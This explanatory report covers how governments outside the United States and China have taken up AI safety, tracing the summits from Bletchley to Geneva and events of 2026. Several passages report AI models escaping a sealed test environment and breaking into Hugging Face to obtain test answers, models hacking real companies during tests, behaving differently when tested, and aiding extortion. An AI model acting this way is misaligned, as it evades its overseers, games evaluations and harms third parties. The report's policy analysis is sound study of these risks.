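# International awareness of AI safety outside the United States and China

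## What counts as awareness of AI safety, and which countries are in question?

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems, whether caused by misuse, accidents or loss of human control. Companies in the United States and China train most of the leading models, but people in nearly every other country use them. Governments in Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America have had to decide how seriously to take the dangers of a technology that their countries mostly do not build.

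Most of the governments in question are middle powers, meaning countries with significant economic or diplomatic influence that are not superpowers. In AI, the only superpowers are the United States and China. *Capability club*, a commentary from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), counts the European Union, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea as middle powers. Singapore also belongs in the group because of its skilled people, and the richer Gulf states because of their money. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil, Chile and Mexico have smaller AI industries but have also joined the discussion.

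### What the terms mean

Two ministers can both endorse "safe AI" and mean quite different things, because the term has no universally agreed definition. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* acknowledged this in 2023 and described AI safety as the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, to anyone from a single person to the whole world. This covers a biased hiring tool as well as a catastrophe. Officials also stretch the term to fit their own concerns. In his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw tied AI safety closely to inclusion and institutional readiness. Several governments now prefer the narrower term "AI security", which covers effects on national security such as cyberattacks and weapons.

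The International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts helped produce under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the closest thing to a shared set of definitions. Its glossary defines frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and analysing images. An evaluation is a systematic assessment, before or after release, of a model's capabilities, vulnerabilities and potential effects. Evaluations have become harder to trust because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each.

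Misuse is the easiest risk to picture. In 2025 a criminal used Anthropic's coding agent for data theft and extortion, and the agent chose which data to steal and how much ransom to demand, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*.

AI can cause harm by accident, without a criminal using it. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into three real companies during tests of their hacking skills. A misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the test environment had left the models connected to the internet. One model, told to attack a fictional company, found a real one with the same name and took several hundred rows of its data, according to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026).

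A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models tried to cheat in a hacking test. They found a software flaw unknown to the company, used it to escape the sealed test environment, worked out that the answers were probably on Hugging Face, a public library of AI models and software, and broke into its systems to get them. The episode is an early sign of loss of control because OpenAI's models left the test environment on their own initiative, whereas Anthropic's models had attacked because people told them to and set up the test incorrectly.

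The intrusion was only a sign of loss of control, because Hugging Face detected it. In a full loss of control, AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. Bengio and colleagues write that this would require a system with the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and people who deploy it where it has the access to do damage. In February 2026, they judged that existing systems showed such capabilities only in rudimentary form and mostly in laboratories. They also noted that experts disagree widely. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

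### Four levels of awareness

A country can be "aware" of all this in very different degrees, and the word is of little use until one separates them.

| Level | What it means | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People have heard of the risk | Survey answers, press coverage, mentions in speeches and parliamentary debates |
| 2 | They accept it as real | Signed declarations and official assessments that name the risk; surveys on how likely or serious people think it is |
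| 3 | The state builds an institution for it | A body with staff, a budget, a mandate and access to the models |
| 4 | Laws or conduct change because of it | Binding duties and their enforcement; a release that a developer delays; a system that a ministry keeps out of critical use |

The first level of awareness is the easiest to reach and to overestimate. More than half the population uses AI in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, compared with under 10% in many poorer economies. These figures can't replace asking people what they know, because a person can talk to a chatbot every day without having heard of loss of control.

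The usual example of the second level is the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments stated after a 2023 summit in England that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". Signing such a declaration takes little effort. More than 30 countries and international organisations have nominated an expert to advise on the International AI Safety Report, which takes slightly more effort because officials have to find a suitable person. Nominating someone still doesn't commit a government to anything, and the panel doesn't endorse any policy.

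Money and staff are harder to fake. Awareness at the third level usually takes the form of an AI safety institute, a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI and advises on its risks, usually without power to regulate. Britain's AI Security Institute, for instance, tests leading systems before their public release. An institute's founding papers show which dangers the government had in mind. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* named disinformation, sophisticated cyberattacks and help with chemical weapons. An office that is called a safety institute but has no access to unreleased models is weak evidence of awareness beyond the second level.

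The fourth level takes the most care to establish, because an AI law may have little to do with safety. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report* records that Japan, South Korea and Italy each passed a national AI law in 2025, but ECFR describes Japan's as focused on innovation. The EU's AI Act is a clearer case. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, it requires the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to address chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, cyber offences and the possibility of AI acting outside human control.

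Conduct may be changing too. Commission officials said that both companies had told them about the summer's hacking incidents before the public heard. In early December 2026 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies to its questions. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The "because of it" part of the table is usually the hardest to prove, and the Act may not have caused these early warnings. A company might well brief a large market's regulator out of ordinary prudence.

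A country need not reach these levels in order. A parliament can legislate on a danger that most voters have never heard of, and a ministry can do nothing about one that worries the public. The public, researchers and government of one country may each be at a different level.

### The AI industry outside the two leaders

According to ECFR, the United States and China together released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, and the rest of the world released 13. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Britain and Hong Kong. The apparent fall from 13 should be treated with caution, because releases dropped in every major region that year and the newer chart shows only selected places.

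Epoch AI, the research group behind the data, picks models by hand for technical advance, historical importance or citations. It credits a country whenever at least one author belongs to an institution based there, so a single model can count for more than one country. Stanford's separate tally by company lists the work of DeepMind, a London laboratory, under Google, its American owner. Google had 12 notable models in 2025 and Britain had one, which suggests that the national tally also credits most of DeepMind's work to the United States. Britain therefore hosts more frontier research than its count implies, though a foreign company owns it. South Korea's total of five more clearly reflects domestic work, since LG AI Research accounts for four notable models. It is the only organisation from outside the United States, China and Hong Kong among the 20 that Stanford lists.

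Countries outside the United States and China are better represented when models are counted over a longer period. Epoch AI's running total of large-scale models includes 45 from the EU and 42 from Britain, though more than half of all such models are American and a quarter are Chinese. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, however, every model to hold the lead since 2023 has come from the United States, with Chinese models seven months behind on average.

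Computing power explains much of this. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. Five American companies own roughly 71% of the world total, so they probably own some of the computing power located in those other countries. Those countries also use little of it to train frontier systems. Poleg charted Epoch's model database in August 2026 and found that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute.

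AI hardware depends on a different set of countries. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, although it began producing in the United States as well in 2025. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the world's only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which chipmakers need for the most advanced processors. These machines print circuit patterns onto silicon using light with a very short wavelength, 13.5 nanometres. ASML builds about 70 a year, according to Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints*. It relies on two German firms, Zeiss for mirrors that no one else can make and Trumpf for lasers, and on a subsidiary in San Diego for the light source.

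South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung dominate the fast memory that sits beside AI processors. Closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), a market analysis, estimates their share at about 88% and Japan's share of certain chipmaking materials at more than 90%, though both numbers are best treated as rough. Even China depends on other countries at some points, and Germany and South Korea purified about 69% of China's silicon, according to the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge.

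AI talent is more widely spread than computing power. The United States still has the most AI researchers and developers, but Switzerland and Singapore have more per head, and South Korea leads in AI patents per head. Stanford HAI also found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, with the steepest decline in the last year. That leaves more of them at home or in third countries, where a national institute could in principle hire them.

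The Gulf states have capital and cheap energy, but Semafor's *The global AI race is increasingly multipolar* (2024) reported that they had struggled to attract skilled staff, a problem money had not yet solved. The EU's main asset is a large market under a single AI law, which foreign developers must obey to sell there.

### Whether awareness in these countries matters

A sceptic can make a strong case that awareness elsewhere does not matter, because the United States and China build the systems and their choices therefore decide how safe the systems are. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, calls the race a contest between those two countries and adds that it is mainly the companies making the models that understand their strengths and weaknesses. Experts cited in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) also expect the future of AI to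 depend significantly on what Washington and Beijing do. Even the Dutch hold on chipmaking may matter less than it seems. Dylan interviewed former American and Dutch officials about export controls and concluded that ASML on its own had given the Netherlands little leverage. How much influence middle powers have, alone or together, remains in dispute.

But awareness might be useful for more than influencing Washington. Bengio and colleagues set out three conditions for loss of control, and one of them, deployment, is partly up to the country that uses the system. A government in Tokyo or Nairobi decides whether an AI agent may run part of the electricity grid, move money between banks or act without a person's approval, and it can decide badly if no one there understands the risk. Misuse also crosses borders. A hospital in a country that has never trained a model can lose its records to an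 extortionist who uses AI.

Countries that depend on American models can lose access to them. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its most advanced model, Mythos. Less than two weeks earlier, the company had extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Washington later lifted the order. While it was in force, those governments could not use the model to find security holes in their own networks or test for themselves what it might do in someone else's hands, so they had to rely on what their own experts had already learned.

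## How did the concern get from a few universities to government summits?

Governments outside the United States and China heard about biased algorithms and careless use of personal data years before they heard about loss of control over AI. Few researchers worried about catastrophe, and officials mostly treated the subject as speculation. In November 2023, catastrophic risk became the theme of an international summit. The hosts of the next summit, six months later, left "safety" out of its name.

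### The early centres

Two of the first institutions to study AI as a possible cause of catastrophe were at English universities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed at Cambridge in 2012. Both studied existential risks, which could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, including AI, engineered diseases and nuclear war. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than people might pursue a badly specified goal in ways its makers could no longer stop. The same year, the Cambridge physicist Stephen Hawking warned that full AI could end the human race.

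DeepMind made such arguments harder to dismiss. The London company started in 2010 and first built systems that played games. Its AlphaGo program later beat the world champion at Go, a complex board game. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), dates the first British concern about catastrophic AI to around 2012 and links it to the progress of companies like DeepMind. All three work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside Bostrom's institute, so they are writing partly about their own circle.

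Researchers in Montreal took up the subject later. Yoshua Bengio had made the city a leading centre for deep learning, the method behind modern AI. In 2018 he and other researchers there helped to produce the Montreal Declaration, which dealt mainly with privacy, fairness and democratic participation. He began to warn publicly about catastrophic risk in 2023, as did Geoffrey Hinton, the British scientist whose team in Toronto had shown the power of deep learning in 2012. Their warnings carried more weight than a philosopher's could because they had helped to invent the technology.

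### The risks that governments knew first

Parliaments took up AI ethics, the study of whether automated systems treat people fairly and respect their rights, before AI safety because there were already real cases to examine. In October 2016 a House of Commons committee raised concerns about bias in AI systems, though it wanted more study before any regulation. In 2018 a House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines but set the subject aside, calling many hopes and fears about AI "out of kilter with reality" and the real risks "far more mundane, yet still pressing". Its members worried about biased algorithms, privacy and the market power of a few large technology companies.

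Other governments took a similar approach. The European Commission launched an expert group in June 2018 to consider data protection, digital rights and ethical standards. In May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted principles for AI in which safety was one of several goals, alongside inclusiveness, fairness, transparency and accountability.

The two traditions meant different things by "risk". Ethicists meant harm from systems already in use, where one could in principle find the victim, such as an applicant wrongly refused a loan by a bank's software. The researchers at Oxford and Cambridge were concerned with harm that future systems might cause, possibly to everyone.

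They also needed different remedies. If the harm comes from the way a bank uses software, the banking regulator can deal with it. British governments based their whole policy on this idea and promised to regulate the use of AI "rather than the technology itself". But a model that can resist correction or help someone make a weapon has that ability before any bank or hospital adopts it. A government worried about this has to look at the developer, and no British regulator had that job.

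British officials sometimes mentioned catastrophic risk from AI before the government had built anything to deal with it. In 2019, Prime Minister Boris Johnson asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators". Ritchie and colleagues found that no immediate policy followed. The government's 2021 AI strategy proposed future work on catastrophic dangers in a section near the end, and a 2022 policy paper asked regulators to concentrate on high-risk concerns rather than "hypothetical" ones.

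### The turn of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few weeks after Rishi Sunak became Britain's prime minister, and by early 2023 it had 100 million monthly users. In March 2023 Sunak's government still put growth ahead of emerging risks, in a white paper that called specific regulation of such models "premature".

At about the same time, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of models larger than GPT-4 for six months. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, the British technology investor Ian Hogarth and the head of the Cambridge centre all signed it. Members of Parliament took up the argument. The Conservative Damian Collins cited the letter and said companies should have to show that their systems were safe. Lord Clement-Jones had chaired the Lords committee on AI and came from the tradition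 that had favoured regulating AI by its use. He called the government's plan "toothless exhortation" and objected that it left AI development unregulated wherever no regulator existed.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could speak freely, and the chief executives of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. The three executives had met Sunak that month and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Sunak announced one in June. He also put Hogarth in charge of a £100 million government taskforce, originally meant mainly to build up Britain's own AI capacity, and shifted its focus to safety.

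In 2018, before the alarm about AI safety, the Lords committee had proposed a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI, to take place by the end of 2019. Sunak took up the idea of a summit but made it about safety.

The companies' role invites suspicion because the executives who lobbied Sunak ran the firms most likely to benefit from rules built around "frontier AI". Critics of that policy category objected that such rules would centralise power and draw attention to speculative dangers. But company lobbying can't explain Hinton's resignation or why scientists wanted the same companies to stop training larger models. Sunak also had his own motives. He wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of AI safety regulation, and he was looking for growth in a weak economy. Days before the summit he said that developers should not be "marking their own homework", but in the same speech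 he declined to rush into regulation.

### Bletchley and Seoul

| Summit | Official name | Who endorsed the main text | What companies promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Four developers would allow testing before release |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU. China signed neither text | 16 companies would publish safety frameworks and hold back models that were too dangerous |
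| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | About 60 countries and blocs, including China but not the United States or Britain | The frameworks promised in Seoul fell due |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | 91 countries and organisations, including the United States, China and Britain | Two voluntary commitments, broadly to study AI's effects |
| Geneva, June 2027 | Geneva AI Summit | Planned | Planned |

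Britain kept the Bletchley meeting small, with about 100 people from some 30 countries. Hawks in Sunak's party opposed inviting China, while his advisers thought an agreement without China would mean far less. A Chinese delegation came and endorsed the declaration.

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) covers both traditions. One paragraph addresses fairness, bias, privacy and human rights. In the next, on frontier AI, the governments acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns and wrote of "unintended issues of control". Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil and Chile endorsed the declaration along with richer countries. The governments accepted no specific duties, but they resolved to identify risks together, develop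 their own policies and meet again.

The practical results came from separate agreements. Britain turned its taskforce into the first AI safety institute, and the United States set up its own. Governments also commissioned the scientific assessment that became the International AI Safety Report. Four large developers had agreed to let governments examine their models before release, but Britain had no law to enforce that promise. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cited a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the British institute that access.

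South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit, six months after the first. Its three official texts treat safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). This agenda was broader than Bletchley's, but the ministers also described loss of control more precisely than the Bletchley Declaration had. They recognised that severe risks could come from a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, whether by getting around safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by copying and adapting itself without permission. They also recognised the risk that a model could help with chemical or biological weapons.

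Governments would find it hard to act on a shared concern without saying how much risk is too much, so the ministers planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds, the levels at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

China signed neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministers' statement, but the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) records that Chinese officials, academics and companies attended in person and took part in the safety discussions. Brazil and Ireland, which had endorsed Bletchley, did not sign the ministers' statement either, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories.

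The most specific result of the Seoul summit was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of promises by sixteen companies. Nine were American. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework setting out how it measures the risks of its most advanced models, which risks it would consider intolerable, and what it would do to stay below that threshold. If safeguards could not keep a model below the threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy" it.

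This went further than the pledge on testing, because a company that kept its word might have to give up a product. But each company would set its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and would judge for itself whether it had crossed them. Bengio welcomed the commitments and said regulation would have to accompany them.

The leaders also agreed to connect their safety institutes, which led to what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. South Korea promised to create its own institute. *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* (Korea Economic Institute, 2024) mentions plans for the wider group to meet in San Francisco later that year.

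### Paris, and the retreat from "safety"

France invited more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries to its AI Action Summit. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism about AI and attract investment, and announced commitments of more than €109 billion for France over the following years. The programme covered culture, jobs, energy and access for poorer countries.

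The joint statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) has one short paragraph on safety. In it, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation and "noted" the companies' commitments. The only danger they promised there to keep addressing was AI's threat to the integrity of information. The statement does not mention catastrophic harm, weapons, loss of control, or the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then.

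Many of the companies had published their frameworks by the deadline, but CSIS noted that none presented one at the summit, preferring to show new products. Researchers discussed loss of control at side events. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a missed opportunity.

The summit hosts had begun to shift the emphasis away from safety while Joe Biden was president. Seoul's title did not include the word "safety", and the leaders there referred to the coming "AI Action Summit" in May 2024, six months before the American election. Donald Trump returned to the White House a few weeks before the Paris summit, where his vice-president, JD Vance, opened his speech by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety (Shivaram 2025).

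Their own interests explain much of this. A country that invites the world's investors has reason to advertise its opportunities, and many of the 100 countries on the guest list have little access to AI and want more. The Trump administration then deepened the retreat. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days of the summit, and the American institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

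The pattern continued at the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, when its leaders met in Canada in June 2025. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, observed that the leaders' statement on AI was mainly about growth, prosperity and competitiveness. They suggested that the speed of AI progress had pushed governments from cooperating on safety to competing for AI's benefits. That would count against the expectation that more capable systems produce more caution, but the two trends coinciding in one year is weak evidence that one caused the other.

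The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris AI summit declaration, for different stated reasons. The United States reportedly objected to the text's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vance also warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry", according to Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*.

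A British government spokesman said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Five months later, Twycross (2025), a British minister, repeated both objections in reply to a House of Lords question and added that Britain had signed the summit's agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

Not everyone believed Britain's explanation for refusing to sign the declaration. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was difficult to tell exactly what the government disagreed with. Downing Street denied that it had followed Washington, but a British trade association was pleased that the refusal kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Britain was also trying to avoid a quarrel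 over tariffs at the time.

The British complaint described the Paris statement fairly, since the text has almost nothing on national security, but a government can sign a weak text and ask for a stronger one next time. A year later Britain endorsed the broad New Delhi declaration, as did the United States. That declaration did at least have a heading for secure AI, so Britain's endorsement doesn't prove that it was following Washington in Paris, but it makes the suspicion harder to dismiss.

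### New Delhi and Geneva

India presented its summit as a meeting about AI's benefits for everyone. The declaration is organised around seven "chakras", or areas of action: sharing AI resources, economic growth, secure and trusted AI, science, social empowerment, skills, and efficient systems (The Week, *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). AI safety, which had been the whole subject of the Bletchley summit, was now part of one area, secure and trusted AI.

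The declaration had 88 endorsers when India announced it, while *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), a page on the Indian government information portal Vikaspedia, lists 91. The United States endorsed it, which looks odd after its refusal to sign the Paris declaration. One likely reason is that the New Delhi text is explicitly voluntary and stresses respect for national sovereignty, which leaves little for an administration suspicious of multilateral rules to oppose.

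At the New Delhi summit, companies made two promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) describes as voluntary. The Seoul summit also relied on companies' goodwill, but a company gives up far less by promising to study AI's impact than by promising, as companies did in Seoul, to withhold a dangerous model.

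Switzerland offered during the New Delhi summit to host the next one, and the United Arab Emirates will follow in 2028. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, gives the dates as 21 and 22 June 2027 and the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The summit's two priorities are using AI for prosperity and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Fabiola Gianotti, who led the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, will help shape the agenda. The word "safe" has thus returned to the official description, but it refers to how people use AI, whereas the Bletchley signatories were at least as concerned with how companies build it.

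### Empty or wider?

A Bloomberg columnist writing in Mint after New Delhi argued that the summits had decayed into "empty language" that dozens of countries could sign without changing anything. The columnist cited the change in titles, from Safety to Action to Impact, as a record of the drift. After the earlier Paris summit, some European officials had already told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the series, so that governments could concentrate on work under way at the UN and elsewhere. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) found the Indian summit strong on investment but weak on binding commitments.

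Defenders of the summit series can answer that Bletchley was a meeting of selected countries, and that a danger that crosses borders requires more governments to take part. Participation did widen. Three African countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, while seven appear on Canada's list for Paris, together with the African Union Commission. Defenders can also point out that the British and American institutes survived under new names, the Network still exists, and Bengio's panel published another edition of its report in 2026.

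The charge is stronger against the later summits than against the series as a whole. The institutes, the scientific report, the Network and the companies' safety frameworks all date from the Bletchley or Seoul summits. The Paris and New Delhi declarations had more signatories, but those signatories agreed to do less, at least on severe risks.

A larger group does not necessarily have to settle for a weaker text. The Bletchley signatories included China, India, Saudi Arabia and Rwanda, and they still agreed to the word "catastrophic". The governments that joined later in Paris could not accept or reject similar language because their statement did not contain it.

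Countries can now also discuss AI governance outside these summits. The Paris signatories had reaffirmed a plan for a UN dialogue on the subject, and more than 170 countries took part in its first session in Geneva in July 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). That is nearly twice as many as endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The Swiss government says it wants its own summit to establish "stable and effective processes" for international dialogue, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). Governments could use such a process to take up the risk thresholds they planned in Seoul.

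## Have events moved governments more than arguments?

In 2025, governments gave much less attention to the arguments that had brought ministers to Bletchley Park in 2023, although those arguments had not weakened. In April 2026, central banks on both sides of the Atlantic called meetings about a single AI model. Arguments that hardly changed can't by themselves explain why concern rose, fell and rose again. Political scientists have several explanations for why governments take up a subject at a particular time, and each implies a different sequence of events.

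### What each explanation implies about timing

Perhaps experts persuade officials. Haas (1992) called such experts an epistemic community, meaning a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a practical aim. They gain influence when a problem is so technical that officials can't tell what their own country's interests are, and they keep it by taking posts in ministries and international secretariats. If concern about AI spread in this way, it should have grown slowly, appeared first where such experts were numerous, and outlasted any particular scare.

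AI safety researchers fit the definition only partly, because they disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Haas also wrote that officials often seek expert help only after a crisis or shock, and that an expert finding can itself be the shock. A sudden reaction is therefore weaker evidence against his theory than it may seem. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, objected that most later research had focused narrowly on groups of scientists. Her objection matters for AI because company employees and bank supervisors have also helped persuade governments.

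A second possibility is that governments react to accidents and disasters, which political scientists call focusing events. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Interest groups often mobilised afterwards, either to widen the issue or to contain it. If governments do react this way, their attention should jump within days or weeks of an incident, including in countries with few experts. Birkland (2018) was wary of the idea that events hasten policies aimed at the real problem. In his view, an event gives advocates of a policy more effective arguments.

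Governments also watch one another. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (*Introduction*, 2006) describe four ways one country's choices affect another's: coercion, competition, learning and emulation, of which the last three matter most here.

- If governments learn, they should respond after someone publishes evidence, and more strongly when the evidence is stronger. A test of a model is evidence of this kind, though it teaches them about the danger and not about which policy would reduce it.
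- If they emulate, they should respond soon after a government they respect, whether or not anything new has come to light.
- If they compete for investment, they should relax when their rivals relax. Competition over security works differently: alarm should follow when someone else gains a powerful capability, above all in countries that can't get it for themselves.

In the conclusion to a later book on the same subject, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons reported strong support for competition and emulation. They doubted that governments learn the way economics textbooks describe, because learning that way takes too much information. But their cases were economic policies such as taxation and privatisation. The effects of those policies can take years to appear, whereas a laboratory can find out in weeks whether a model can break into a network.

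Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises another pattern, which Baumgartner and Jones proposed in 1993. In their account, a small set of institutions controls both how people define an issue and who may decide on it, so policy stays the same for long periods, then changes abruptly when that control breaks down. Their theory predicts abrupt change but not what will trigger it.

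### Mythos in April

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company withheld the model from the public because of its hacking ability and gave early access to selected partners.

Finance officials were the first to respond to Mythos, Anthropic's new AI. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, summoned the heads of large banks, and a White House adviser spoke on television of "a sense of urgency", according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI*. On Friday 10 April the Bank of Canada, the Canadian finance department and the country's major banks discussed Mythos in their standing group on resilience (Karadeglija, 2026). By Monday the Bank of England had put it on the agenda for meetings with banks, the Treasury, the financial regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss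 Anthropic's Mythos With Banks*, 2026).

That week finance ministers and central bankers were in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. War in the Middle East dominated the talks, but Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026) described Mythos as an added source of dread. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said it "could be really bad" in the wrong hands. G7 finance chiefs discussed whether AI needed an international governance framework but did not agree on next steps, and several European officials pressed their American colleagues to share information (PYMNTS, *Global Finance Chiefs Call for Mythos Information Sharing*). Canada's finance minister called the model a "test case" for how governments prepare for new technologies (Lord 2026, *World must grapple with AI risks*).

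Until then, many officials were relying on Anthropic's own account of its product, and Anthropic could benefit from a reputation for building formidable models. Britain was able to check that account through its AI Security Institute. In the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, testers gave the model access to practice systems and told it to attack them. On expert-level exercises, in which a model must find hidden text by exploiting a system's weaknesses, Mythos succeeded 73% of the time. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the testers estimate would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

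The testers could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target, because their practice networks had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. It also failed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version of Mythos completed the industrial simulation in three of ten attempts and the company network simulation in six.

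### The break-ins and the September warnings

The summer's incidents had victims, whereas nobody had used Mythos to rob a bank. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported it the same day. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" (quoted in *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake*, Claims Journal, 2026). Anthropic followed with its own disclosure, and Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had got into another company's systems during a test.

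Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* adds a case at Google to those at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Google, Meta and Anthropic all blamed wrongly configured tests, which left OpenAI's as the only one of the four cases in which agents had worked their way out themselves. The scale of the OpenAI case became clear slowly, and by late September the company had notified more than 100 organisations possibly affected by its models.

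People inside the companies reacted quickly and publicly. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Fortune (2026)). In early September, Pachocki wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives who believed they could not safely slow the race alone and wanted governments, rivals or outside bodies to impose restraint.

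On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic because neither company was acting responsibly (Huamani (2026)). He warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance of that above 10%. According to Euronews (2026), Coxon thought his colleagues understood the risks but felt trapped because they expected less careful developers to take their place if they slowed down. Within days the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development.

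On 21 September the leaders of 20 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI. They cited both the recent incidents and the warnings from scientists and executives, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

### The explanations against the dates

The table also lists two earlier events: the public letters of 2023 and the arrival in 2025 of models that could do expert-level hacking tasks.

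| Event | Official response within about three months | Time to first response |
|---|---|---|
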